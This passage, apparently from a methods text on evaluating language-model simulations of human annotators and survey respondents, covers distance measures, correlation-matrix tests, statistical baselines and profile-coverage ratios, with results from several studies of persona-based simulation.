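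Random assignment of annotators to items is an assumption, and it may not hold. Leonardelli and colleagues describe the sarcasm data as having four to six outside observers per speaker. If the same observers rated everything a speaker wrote, items by one speaker share several annotators, while items by different speakers share few or none. An average overlap of 0.02 would not show this difference. Assignment is also not random if annotators can skip items, because those who rate two upsetting comments may be the people least bothered by them.

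In the paraphrase data, all four annotators rated all 500 question pairs, so the table is fully crossed, meaning it has no empty cells. This makes it excellent for studying those four people, because any two of them can be compared on 500 items. But four people give almost no information about how labels on different items correlate in a wider population. If two unrelated yes/no items each split four people evenly, their correlation is exactly 1 or −1 a third of the time. The inference data have the same weakness. At least 67 of their 2,000 cells are also empty, because there are only 1,933 labels in total. The number is higher if any annotator gave an item more than one label, which was allowed.

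A good test needs many people who each rate every item. One part of DICES, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, comes close, with more than a hundred raters judging the same 350 conversations. Each pair of conversations therefore shares over a hundred raters, which brings the standard error of a correlation below about 0.1. In surveys, respondents all answer the same questions by default, which may be one reason most tests of joint patterns so far have used survey respondents.

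### What sparse data can show

Even with a sparse dataset, researchers can check whether a model reproduces how much annotators differ in strictness, because the overall yes-rate of someone with 186 yes/no labels has a standard error below four percentage points. They should first subtract from each label the average that the item's other annotators gave it. Otherwise, an annotator may look strict just because she got the worst comments.

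Researchers can also pool items of one kind. MultiPICo contains replies from Twitter and Reddit, so they could test whether people who see more irony than others on Twitter also do so on Reddit. This requires many people who have labelled items from both sources, but no single item needs many annotators. The whole dataset contains about 8.7 million cases in which one person labelled both items in a pair. That count overstates the evidence because the cases come from only 506 people.

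A statistical model can fill in more of the table if we accept its assumptions. Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, noted that three to ten annotators per item may be enough to find the most common label but are far too few to estimate the label rates. Their model sorts items into $K$ clusters and annotators into $L$ clusters, and gives each combination of clusters its own label distribution. With ten item clusters and five annotator clusters, the model has to estimate 50 distributions instead of one for every cell. They wanted better label rates, but the clusters also describe a joint pattern, since people in the same cluster tend to flag the same kinds of item. The model can't represent a link between two particular comments beyond what their clusters explain. It also assumes that items and annotators were matched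 at random.

None of this recovers the distribution of complete answer profiles. Nearly empty rows can also distort comparisons between profiles, as Kumagae and Kaneko point out for surveys. They measured the distance between two people on the questions both had answered, so someone who answered only two questions is at distance zero from everyone who gave the same two answers, and may seem to resemble half the population. They dropped respondents with fewer than ten valid answers out of 100.

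### Reference scores

A simulated panel's raw score means little unless researchers know what scores real people and a simple statistical procedure would get.

The human reference is the score that a second sample of people gets when their labels are treated as the model's output. Kumagae and Kaneko repeatedly drew two non-overlapping samples of 100 respondents from a demographic group and compared them. This requires at least 200 people per group, which left 203 of their 730 groups in one survey and 196 of 603 in the other. All of a person's labels must stay in the same sample, because otherwise that person would appear on both sides of the comparison.

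Reference scores also depend on sample size. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested simulated respondents against 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions. They compared 20% of the employees (53 people) with the rest and got about 0.83 on a combined similarity score with a maximum of 1. A simulated panel of 100 needs a different reference score, so they also scored the real answers of 100 employees against all 263 and got 0.89. A perfect simulator of those 100 people would reach that figure. A new sample of 100 other employees would probably score lower, because the original 100 are part of the group they are compared with.

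For the shuffled null, researchers randomly reassign each item's labels among the annotators who labelled it. This keeps each item's label rates the same, but Ada's new row is a mixture of different annotators' answers. Researchers repeat the shuffle a thousand times and compute the test statistic each time, which shows the values that arise when a person's labels on different items are unrelated beyond what the label rates produce. If the statistic for the original human data doesn't differ from these values, the dataset can't test the joint pattern, and there is no point in scoring a model on it.

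The shuffle can run across all annotators or within groups. Shuffling across all annotators also removes any association that comes from differences between groups, such as older people objecting more to both swearing and jokes. Shuffling within age groups keeps the associations that come from age. A model that beats the first null but not the second has learned only about age groups, not about the individuals in them.

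The independent sampler draws each label at random from that item's human label rates. If 30% of people flag a comment, each simulated annotator flags it with probability 0.3, whatever else that annotator has flagged. Its output resembles shuffled data, except that the rates match only on average and a researcher can generate as many rows as needed. Kumagae and Kaneko use it as a procedure that has the exact rates but no information about individual people, as do Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė.

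A Gaussian copula adds dependence between pairs of items. It starts from normally distributed numbers $z_1,\dots,z_m$, one per item, with a correlation matrix $\Sigma$ that the researcher estimates from the human data. It then turns each number into a label:

$$y_j=F_j^{-1}\big(\Phi(z_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $F_j^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the human labels on item $j$. For an item that 30% of people flag, this means that the simulated annotator flags it if $z_j$ is in the top 30% of the normal distribution. Correlated $z$s produce correlated labels, and the label rates stay right.

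To estimate $\Sigma$, Kumagae and Kaneko replaced each answer with a normal score based on its rank and computed the correlations of those scores. They then shrank the matrix towards a simpler one, because about half of their groups had fewer usable respondents than questions. For yes/no items, this procedure makes the simulated labels less correlated than the human ones. The scores take only two values, so their correlation equals that of the human labels, and converting the $z$s to labels then weakens it. If human labels on two evenly split items correlate at 0.5, the $z$s will too, but the simulated labels will correlate at only 0.33. The $z$s would have to correlate at 0.71 for the simulated labels to correlate at 0.5. Annotation researchers, whose labels are often binary, should correct for this, or the baseline will be too easy for language models to beat. Unordered categories pose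 a further problem, since the method requires an arbitrary order for them.

A latent class model produces dependence by dividing annotators into a few hidden types. Each type has its own label rates, and within a type all labels are independent:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m)=\sum_{c}\pi_c\prod_{j}P(y_j\mid c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of annotators in class $c$. Two classes reproduce matrix A exactly, one that always says yes and one that never does. Matrix B needs four. Kumagae and Kaneko used two classes, which is enough to ask whether a language model does better than a population with just two kinds of people.

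Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė include other baselines. One gives everyone in a demographic group the group's rounded average answers, which gets the differences between groups right but removes all variety within them. Another averages the answers of the five people with the most similar demographics.

A baseline such as a copula has an unfair advantage if it is fitted to the same people it will be tested against, because the language model has never seen their answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore fitted one version only to the 163 employees outside their test sample. Kumagae and Kaneko compared fitting to the test respondents with fitting to other respondents, on a scale where 1 is the human reference and higher is worse. In the World Values Survey, fitting to other respondents raised the copula's score from 1.047 to 1.088 and the independent sampler's from 1.156 to 1.165. The copula's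 score worsened more because it has thousands of correlations to estimate. In their American election survey, the copula's score improved slightly, from 1.120 to 1.109, but only because most of the new fits included people whom the ordinary fit had left out. So many answers were missing that these fits had to fill the gaps with medians, which allowed them to include those people.

In MultiPICo, hardly any pairs of items share enough annotators to estimate an entry of $\Sigma$. An annotator copula is therefore practical only for a fully crossed block of items, while the shuffle and the independent sampler also work on sparse data.

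### Distances between label rates

Before testing joint patterns, researchers check how close the model's label rates are to the human ones. The simplest measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences over all labels:

$$d(p,q)=\sum_c |p_c-q_c|.$$

If half the annotators flag a comment and the model predicts 60%, the distance is 0.2, made up of 0.1 for "toxic" and 0.1 for "not toxic". The largest possible distance is 2. Leonardelli and colleagues used this distance for the irony and inference data. Earlier editions of the competition used cross-entropy. The organisers dropped it after a 2024 study, co-written by one of them, found that it behaves counterintuitively. One drawback is that a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0 for an item on which everyone agrees but 0.69 for one that splits people evenly.

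Manhattan distance doesn't account for the order of the labels. For the curt "hi" that four people rated for sarcasm, the human distribution was a half on 1, a quarter on 2 and a quarter on 3. Moving the quarter on 3 to either 4 or 6 gives the same Manhattan distance of 0.5, although 6 is much further from 3. The Wasserstein distance also measures how far the probability has to move, so it is 0.25 for the move to 4 and 0.75 for the move to 6. Leonardelli and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance for the sarcasm and paraphrase scales.

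Jensen–Shannon divergence is common in survey studies. It compares both distributions with their average $m=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 and, like Manhattan distance, ignores the order of the answer options. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a model predicts that everyone will flag a comment that only half of people flag, the divergence is 0.31 and the distance is 0.56, so results from different papers may not be comparable. Neither number shows in which direction a model errs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report the spread of answers separately, because language models most often fail by using too narrow a part of the scale.

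All these distances have a floor above zero, because the human rates come from a sample. Suppose a comment would split the whole population evenly and the model correctly predicts 50%. Five annotators can't split evenly. With probability 20/32 they split three to two, which puts the observed rate 0.1 away from the truth. With probability 10/32 they split four to one, and the gap is 0.3. With probability 2/32 they all agree, and it is 0.5. The average gap is

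$$\frac{20\times0.1+10\times0.3+2\times0.5}{32}=0.1875,$$

and adding up both labels doubles it to 0.375. That is the expected Manhattan distance of a perfect prediction.

| Annotators per item | Floor for an item that splits 50/50 | Floor for an item that splits 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| 20 | 0.176 | 0.103 |
| 50 | 0.112 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.047 |

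The floor matters because it doesn't raise every model's score equally. With five annotators, a prediction of 60% for the evenly split comment has an expected distance of 0.375, the same as the correct prediction. For a comment that 10% of people would flag, the correct prediction has an expected distance of 0.236, while the false prediction that nobody will flag it gets 0.2. Manhattan distance favors predictions near the median of the observed rates, and in most samples of five, nobody flags such a comment. On data like MultiPICo, a model can therefore improve its score by predicting less disagreement than there is.

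Squared differences don't have this problem. If the true rate is $p$, the model predicts $q$ and $n$ annotators produce the observed rate $\hat p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-q)^2\big]=(p-q)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The correct prediction always has the lowest expected score. Researchers can also remove the floor by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$, an unbiased estimate of the last term, and averaging over many items.

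The human reference compares two groups of people, so it contains sampling noise from both. On an evenly split item, two groups of five annotators have an expected Manhattan distance of 0.49, against 0.375 for a model that states the correct rate. A model can therefore score better than the human reference on label rates simply because its stated rate has no sampling noise. For a fair comparison, the model should produce five simulated labels per item, matching the number of annotators in each group. Even with 100 respondents on each side, Kumagae and Kaneko found Jensen–Shannon distances of about 0.08 to 0.11, both for a second human sample and for generators they had fitted to the human rates.

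## Testing whether labels on different items go together as they do in people

The most direct test of a joint pattern is to correlate the labels on each pair of items across the human annotators who labelled both, do the same for the simulated annotators, and compare the two sets of correlations. Fifty comments make 1,225 pairs. The human and simulated panels should be the same size, and if the humans skipped some items, researchers should delete simulated labels in the same pattern, so that both sets of correlations have about the same amount of sampling noise.

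For yes/no labels, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is easy to compute, but the label rates limit its range. If 50% of annotators flag one comment and 10% flag another, the correlation can't exceed one third, even if everyone who flags the second comment also flags the first. A model with the wrong label rates can therefore get the correlations wrong even if it links the items correctly. The polychoric correlation avoids most of this problem. It treats each ordered label as a coarse measurement of a normally distributed leaning, as the Gaussian copula does, and estimates the correlation between the two leanings, which would be 1 in this example. It needs plenty of data, though, because with yes/no labels the estimate is 1 or −1 whenever one of the four combinations of answers doesn't occur. Unordered categories need another measure, such as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and has no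 sign.

### Comparing two sets of correlations

Let $u_i^{\text{hum}}$ and $u_i^{\text{sim}}$ be the human and simulated correlations for pair $i$, out of $n$ pairs. There are two common ways to compare them. The matrix correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, and the root-mean-square error is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u_i^{\text{hum}}-u_i^{\text{sim}}\big)^2}.$$

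The matrix correlation is high if the items that go together most closely in people also do so in the model. The RMSE is low if the model's correlations are close in value to those in people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as in this invented example with three items and two models.

| | Humans | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
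| Items 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Items 2 and 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Matrix correlation with humans | | 1 | −1 |
| RMSE | | 0.258 | 0.253 |

Model X's labels on different items go together in the same pattern as people's, but only a third as strongly. Model Y links every pair of items about equally, yet its RMSE is slightly lower.

The matrix correlation has another weakness, which matters for preference data. When annotators choose between two chatbot replies, it is arbitrary which reply comes first. Suppose item 3 is such a choice and we swap its replies. Every correlation that involves item 3 changes its sign, in the human data and in both models. The RMSE stays the same, but model Y's matrix correlation goes from −1 to 0.94. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the step that subtracts the averages and computing

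$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^{\text{hum}}u_i^{\text{sim}}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i^{\text{hum}})^2\,\sum_i (u_i^{\text{sim}})^2}},$$

which is 1 for model X and 0.76 for model Y whichever way round the replies are. Toxicity labels don't have this problem, since "toxic" means the same on every item.

Both scores need to be compared with the human reference, because two samples of people also produce different correlations. If the true correlations have variance $V$ across pairs and each estimate has sampling variance $\sigma^2$, the matrix correlation between two human samples is about $V/(V+\sigma^2)$. Splitting the hundred or so DICES raters into halves of about 50 gives $\sigma^2\approx0.02$. If the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.1, the human reference would be only 0.33, and a model that scored 0.3 would match the human correlations nearly as well as a second group of people would.

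The shuffled null is at the other end of the scale. Shuffling each item's labels brings all the correlations near zero, so the matrix correlation with the original data is also near zero and the RMSE is roughly the typical size of a human correlation. A model can have a higher RMSE than the shuffled data. If human labels correlate at 0.2 on every pair and the model's correlate at 0.5, the model's RMSE is 0.3, while that of the shuffled data is about 0.2. Random answers also pull correlations towards zero, so a model with exaggerated correlations can lower its RMSE by answering less consistently.

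Researchers should measure the uncertainty of either score by resampling whole annotators. Resampling the 1,225 pairs instead would treat them as independent, although they all come from the same few people.

### Measures of overall consistency

A single number can also summarise how tightly all the items hang together. Cronbach's alpha is one such number. When all items have the same variance, it depends only on the number of items $m$ and their average correlation $\bar r$:

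$$\alpha_{\text{Cronbach}}=\frac{m\bar r}{1+(m-1)\bar r}.$$

The second measure comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the items that varies most between annotators. This first component accounts for a share $\lambda_1/m$ of the total variance, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix $R$. The share is $1/m$ if the items are uncorrelated and 1 if a single scale determines every label.

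Effective dependence is commonly defined as $1-(\det R)^{1/m}$, though some versions use a slightly different exponent. It is 0 when no items are correlated and 1 when some item is an exact linear function of the others. For normally distributed variables, the total correlation is $-\tfrac12\log_2\det R$ bits, so effective dependence is a rescaled version of it that measures only linear relationships.

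The table shows how the three measures respond to four items with different patterns.

| Pattern | Cronbach's alpha | Share of first component | Effective dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlations | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| All pairs correlate at 0.5 | 0.80 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Two camps: 0.5 within each pair of similar items, −0.5 between the pairs | −1.33 | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Two unrelated pairs, each correlating at 0.8 | 0.59 | 45% | 0.40 |

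Alpha detects a general tendency to say yes or no. It misses the two camps, where annotators objected to swearing or to jokes but not both, because the positive and negative correlations cancel. The first component detects a single division among annotators, whether the items correlate positively or negatively. Effective dependence also detects smaller clusters, which is why it is highest for the two unrelated pairs. None of the three depends on which items are linked. If a model linked swearing items to jokes about nuns instead of to each other, all three could still match the human values exactly, so they can't replace the pairwise comparison.

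### A test on the World Values Survey

Early work on simulated respondents paid more attention to separate answers than to how answers relate to each other. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues reported that simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording and timing of the prompt, as *Answering the persona, not the person* recounts. When researchers did look at relationships, they mostly compared associations between two variables or regression coefficients. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) give Bisbee and colleagues as an example in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. A regression of one attitude on age and party shows how a persona relates to an answer, but not how two answers go together.

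In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared whole correlation matrices. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups of respondents: men, women, two age groups, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. They simulated each group with a small language model, Phi-3, using two methods. One was a persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of Phi-3, each trained on what members of one group had written on Reddit, for instance in a forum where people ask Germans questions. Each method produced 500 answers to every question for each group.

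OpinionGPT matched human label rates more closely than persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. Its answers also varied more, often more than people's, whereas persona prompts tended to produce a single stereotypical answer.

To correlate the questions across the ten groups, Williams and colleagues left out 18 questions with unordered answers and averaged the answers to each remaining question within each group. They repeated the analysis with the questions combined into 12 topics.

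| | Matrix correlation, questions | RMSE, questions | Matrix correlation, topics | RMSE, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Shuffled group averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

OpinionGPT had the lower error on single questions but reproduced the pattern of correlations less well than persona prompting. Both methods were so far from the human reference that the choice between them hardly matters. Williams and colleagues suggest that training OpinionGPT separately for each group may have let the groups drift apart, whereas all the persona prompts ran on one unchanged model. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

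The confidence intervals around these scores are narrow, at most about 0.02 wide for single questions. But they come from resampling the generated answers and don't account for the uncertainty of basing every correlation on ten groups. The groups also overlap, since a conservative German woman over 30 counts in four of them.

### Correlations between groups and between people

With ten groups, shuffling the averages produces correlations with a variance of 1/9, so the shuffled averages' RMSE of 0.849 implies that the human correlations have a typical size of about 0.78. Individuals' answers to 175 assorted questions about family, religion, politics and security aren't nearly that strongly correlated. The correlations are this large because they are between group averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between people.

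In the smallest example, two equally large groups answer yes or no to two items. In the first group, 30% say yes to each item, and in the second, 70% do. The two items' group averages therefore have a correlation of 1, but the correlation across individuals depends on how the answers to the two items overlap within each group.

| Within each group | Yes to both, first group | Yes to both, second group | Yes to both, overall | Correlation across people |
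|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0% | 40% | 20% | −0.2 |
| Independent answers | 9% | 49% | 29% | 0.16 |
| The same people say yes to both | 30% | 70% | 50% | 1 |

In the middle row, the covariance across people is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04, and dividing by 0.25, the variance of each item, gives a correlation of 0.16. So a group-level correlation of 1 is compatible with a correlation across people that is slightly negative, weak or perfect. Social scientists use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring a correlation across people from a group-level one.

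Kumagae and Kaneko turned this into a proof about the score. If we take any simulated population and shuffle the answers to each question separately among the respondents within each group, each group's average on each question stays the same. The correlations across groups depend only on those averages, and the matrix correlation depends only on those correlations. The score therefore stays exactly the same, even though the shuffle has broken up every respondent's answer profile. Human data shuffled this way get a perfect 1 when scored against the original human data.

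Their experiments support this. They used several hundred demographic groups per survey, each defined by up to eight attributes. Their independent sampler scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human data. On the American election survey, both figures were 0.999. The latent class model, which links a respondent's answers to one another, scored slightly lower on the World Values Survey, at 0.982. It did better on the respondent coverage gap, their own measure of answer profiles.

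The score still detects real failures. On the World Values Survey, the language models Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B scored only 0.67 and 0.55, so they misjudged how differences between groups on one question relate to differences on another. Kumagae and Kaneko accept the score as valid for that purpose and object only to using it in place of a test of respondents. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had to work with groups because the model had answered each question separately. They suggest generating each respondent's answers in sequence, with every answer depending on the earlier ones, and correlating those answers directly.

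The proof doesn't apply to correlations across individual annotators, because shuffling labels within groups changes them. Researchers can separate the two levels by computing the correlations on the raw labels and again after subtracting each group's average from its members' labels. In the example, the second calculation gives −0.43, 0 and 1 for the three rows. Like the shuffle within groups, this shows whether a model has learned only how groups differ.

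### Simulated people who are too consistent

Political scientists use the word constraint for how far a person's opinion on one issue limits their opinions on others. If a person's beliefs were perfectly constrained, we could predict their view of gun control from their view of taxes. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured constraint in 28 language models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, a large US survey. They gave the models demographic personas and computed polychoric correlations between answers to 52 attitude questions across respondents.

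Barrie and Cerina then compared the share of the first component and the effective dependence, and by both measures the simulated people were substantially more constrained than the real ones. When they held the persona's traits constant, constraint fell far more in the models than in the survey, so much of the excess came from the demographic description. The models also exaggerated the main line of division and lacked the secondary ones. A population like that would contain recognisable liberals and conservatives but too few people who, say, favour high taxes and oppose abortion.

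Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same excess on three US surveys with models from three families. Answers on different issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people, while the correlations in two human samples differed by at most 8%. Correlations between answers on the same issue, which are strong in people too, were inflated less. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable model in the comparison, had the largest excess, so using a better model doesn't seem to be enough to fix the problem. On one of the surveys, the correlations across issues were still 1.5 and 2.4 times the human level after Bang and colleagues matched every question's overall answer rates to people's.

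Separate queries limit how strongly two answers can correlate, but these results are still possible because the limit rises with the share of variance that the persona accounts for. *Answering the persona, not the person* estimated this share for 15 questions in the European Social Survey, using simulated respondents that each had the attributes of a real one. The attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, but for 70% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. At 70%, even separate queries can produce correlations of up to 0.7, because the persona's excessive influence makes up for the missing individual differences.

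The same study expressed the result as an effective number of dimensions, the participation ratio:

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio would be 15 if the 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if one opinion determined all the others. It was 9.67 for the people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. If the eigenvalues come from a correlation matrix, the ratio equals $m/(1+(m-1)\overline{r^2})$, where $m$ is the number of questions and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation. The typical size of a correlation would then be 0.20 for the people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

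All of these data come from survey respondents. I infer from them that a model would probably also base too many toxicity labels on an annotator's politics if the persona states them. Human annotators also differ in how strict they are overall, which a survey about unrelated political issues hardly measures and a demographic persona doesn't describe. A simulated annotator's labels could therefore follow its stated politics too closely without being consistently strict or lenient enough.

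### One question at a time or all at once

If separate queries restrict the joint pattern, researchers could put the whole questionnaire into one prompt. Lam and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-5.4 and the 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey. They described each respondent to the model with 14 demographic variables and simulated that person 30 times with each approach. Slow sampling, as they call it, used a new session for each question or short block of questions. Fast sampling put all the questions in one prompt and cost half as much. They examined eight statements about the effects of immigration and 19 questions about whether things like divorce or tax evasion are justifiable.

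The simulated answers were moderately accurate on average in both slow and fast sampling, but they varied much less than people's answers. Their standard deviation averaged 24% of the human figure in slow sampling and 23% in fast sampling. On eight of the 27 items, including theft, bribery and terrorism, the model gave practically the same answer for everyone. It came closest to the human spread on homosexuality, with 70% in slow sampling and 66% in fast sampling.

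For the associations between items, Lam and colleagues used Cramér's V.

| | Slow sampling | Fast sampling | Resampled human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration: matrix correlation | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.998 |
| Immigration: average error in V | −0.167 | −0.123 | |
| Ethics: matrix correlation | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.000 |
| Ethics: average error in V | +0.060 | +0.018 | |

Fast sampling did better on every row, though it remained far from the human reference. That reference is slightly too favorable because it compares the survey with a resample of itself rather than with new people, but this makes little difference with 2,012 respondents. The averages also hide large errors on individual pairs. In people, V between the items on casual sex and sex before marriage was 0.40. Slow sampling gave 0.57, and fast sampling gave 0.88, as if the two related questions were nearly the same.

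The immigration result is an exception to the general finding that the model's answers are too consistent, because its answers to the immigration statements were too weakly related. Lost variety is a likelier explanation than separate queries, which probably aren't the cause because the eight statements appear to have shared a prompt even in slow sampling. Nearly every simulated Singaporean agreed that immigrants fill important jobs and strengthen cultural diversity, and an answer that hardly varies does little to distinguish people who differ on something else. V may also reflect people who answered "hard to say" to one statement after another, which a model might rarely do.

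When a model gives every simulated person the same answer to an item, that item's correlation with other items is undefined, so Lam and colleagues had to drop it. That left 21 of the 28 pairs of immigration items and 78 of the 171 pairs of ethics items. More than half of the ethics pairs didn't count towards the score, and those were the pairs on which the model had failed most completely. Researchers who run the test on annotators should report how many pairs they dropped, and could compute a second score that counts each missing correlation as zero. Otherwise a model could score better by giving everyone the same label on the items it simulates worst.

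## Testing whether simulated annotators have human answer profiles

Suppose half of a site's annotators flag each of three comments, and the labels on any two comments have a correlation of 0.6. All three populations in this table fit that description.

| Comments flagged | Human annotators | Model | Gaussian copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| Exactly two | 30% | 0% | 15% |
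| All three | 30% | 40% | 35% |

Annotators who flag one or two comments are spread evenly over the possible choices. The model would score perfectly on label rates and correlations. But 30% of its annotators flag exactly one comment, which no human does, and none flag exactly two, which 30% of humans do. If the site suspends a user when a randomly chosen annotator flags at least two of the three comments, it would suspend this user 60% of the time with human annotators and 40% with simulated ones. The copula gives 50%, because it always makes opposite profiles equally common for items that split evenly, whatever the correlations are.

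Three yes/no questions allow only eight profiles, so researchers can compare how common each one is among human and simulated annotators. With a hundred questions, hardly any two people give the same answers to all of them. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore measure how far each profile is from the nearest one in the other population.

### Distance to the nearest profile

The distance between two yes/no profiles is the share of items on which they differ. For rating scales, Kumagae and Kaneko divide each difference by the largest possible difference on the scale, so answers of 2 and 4 on a five-point scale are 0.5 apart. For questions with unordered options, the distance is 0 if the answers match and 1 otherwise. The average of these distances over all questions that both people answered is called the Gower distance.

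For each human respondent, they find the distance to the nearest simulated respondent. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, $d^{95}_{H\to G}$, which reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst but ignores a few extreme cases. They do the same for the distance from each human to the nearest other human, $d^{95}_{H\to H}$, and from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, $d^{95}_{G\to H}$. Two ratios follow, the respondent coverage gap (RCG) and the off-support ratio (OSR):

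$$\mathrm{RCG}=\frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}},\qquad \mathrm{OSR}=\frac{d^{95}_{G\to H}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}.$$

Ada, Ben, Cem and Dora's labels for the five comments about swearing, jokes and a threat are a small example. Ada and Ben both answered 11001, Cem answered 00111 and Dora answered 00101. Ada and Ben are each at distance 0 from their closest match, while Cem and Dora are each at 0.2 because they differ on one comment in five. Four people are too few to estimate a 95th percentile, so the human-to-human value is the largest of these distances, 0.2.

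| Simulated panel | Largest distance from a human to the nearest simulated annotator | Largest distance from a simulated annotator to the nearest human | RCG | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of Ada | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Shuffled labels: 10101, 10011, 01101, 01001 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

Every member of the panel of Adas matches a real person, but none resembles Cem. Kumagae and Kaneko call this pattern contraction, where the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1. The shuffled panel has the right label rate for every comment but contains profiles that no human has, such as an annotator who flags swearing at a referee and the joke about vicars but neither of the two similar comments. Both ratios are above 1 for this panel.

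A second human sample should score about 1 on both ratios, and a lower score isn't necessarily better. A model that reproduced the human respondents exactly would have a coverage gap of 0, which would suggest that it had memorised their answers. In annotation, the ratios could also be undefined, because the human-to-human distance is zero if nearly all annotators have an exact double. This could happen if most of them flag nothing in a short block of comments. The test would probably work best on a long block with many contested items.

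### Six models on two US surveys

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the World Values Survey, with 2,594 US respondents, and 100 from the American National Election Studies, with 5,453. For each of several hundred demographic groups per survey, they had every model simulate 100 respondents and compared these with 50 random draws of 100 real respondents. The simulations took about 13 million queries per model.

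The calibrated columns give the coverage gap after a correction of the models' answer rates.

| | RCG, World Values Survey | RCG, election survey | Calibrated RCG, World Values Survey | Calibrated RCG, election survey | OSR, World Values Survey | OSR, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 | | | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 | | | 0.946 | 0.976 |
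| Two latent classes | 1.105 | 1.143 | | | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| Independent sampler | 1.158 | 1.250 | | | 0.989 | 1.078 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.332 | 1.137 | 1.194 | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.353 | 1.126 | 1.178 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 | 1.140 | 1.202 | 1.013 | 1.144 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.370 | 1.150 | 1.232 | 0.994 | 1.173 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.347 | 1.145 | 1.217 | 0.992 | 1.213 |
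| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.275 | 1.277 | 1.147 | 1.198 | 0.722 | 0.853 |

Before calibration, all six models did worse on both surveys than the independent sampler, which ignores every link between a respondent's answers. Neither size nor developer predicted which model did best.

Gemini, Gemma and Llama contracted onto typical profiles. The other three models produced off-support profiles on the election survey. Their off-support ratios on the World Values Survey were close to 1, but this doesn't show that their respondents resembled people, because the independent sampler's ratio was also close to 1, at 0.989. The sampler's ratio was probably this close because independently drawn answers produce respondents who are all about equally far from the nearest human, whereas real people range from very typical to very unusual. The two distributions of distances can then have the same 95th percentile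 but differ elsewhere, and at the median the independent sampler's off-support ratio was about 1.19.

The comparison of coverage gaps also depends on the percentile used. When Kumagae and Kaneko used the median, the three contracted models beat the independent sampler in five of their six results. Someone who cares mainly about typical respondents could reasonably prefer those models. The copula did better than every model at every percentile they tried.

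Researchers can look for one kind of contraction without human data by counting the answers that no simulated respondent gives. Doudkin did this for questions that let people tick several options, using panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. In 66 of the 128 pairings of a model with an option, no simulated respondent chose the option. Two of five models produced no American who had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. At that rate, even a sample of 57 independent respondents would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including no one who had. For annotators, the same check would show which labels never appear in the simulated panel. Doudkin also found that average error can hide this problem, since missing a rare option completely adds little to it.

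### Correct answer rates, longer histories and larger panels

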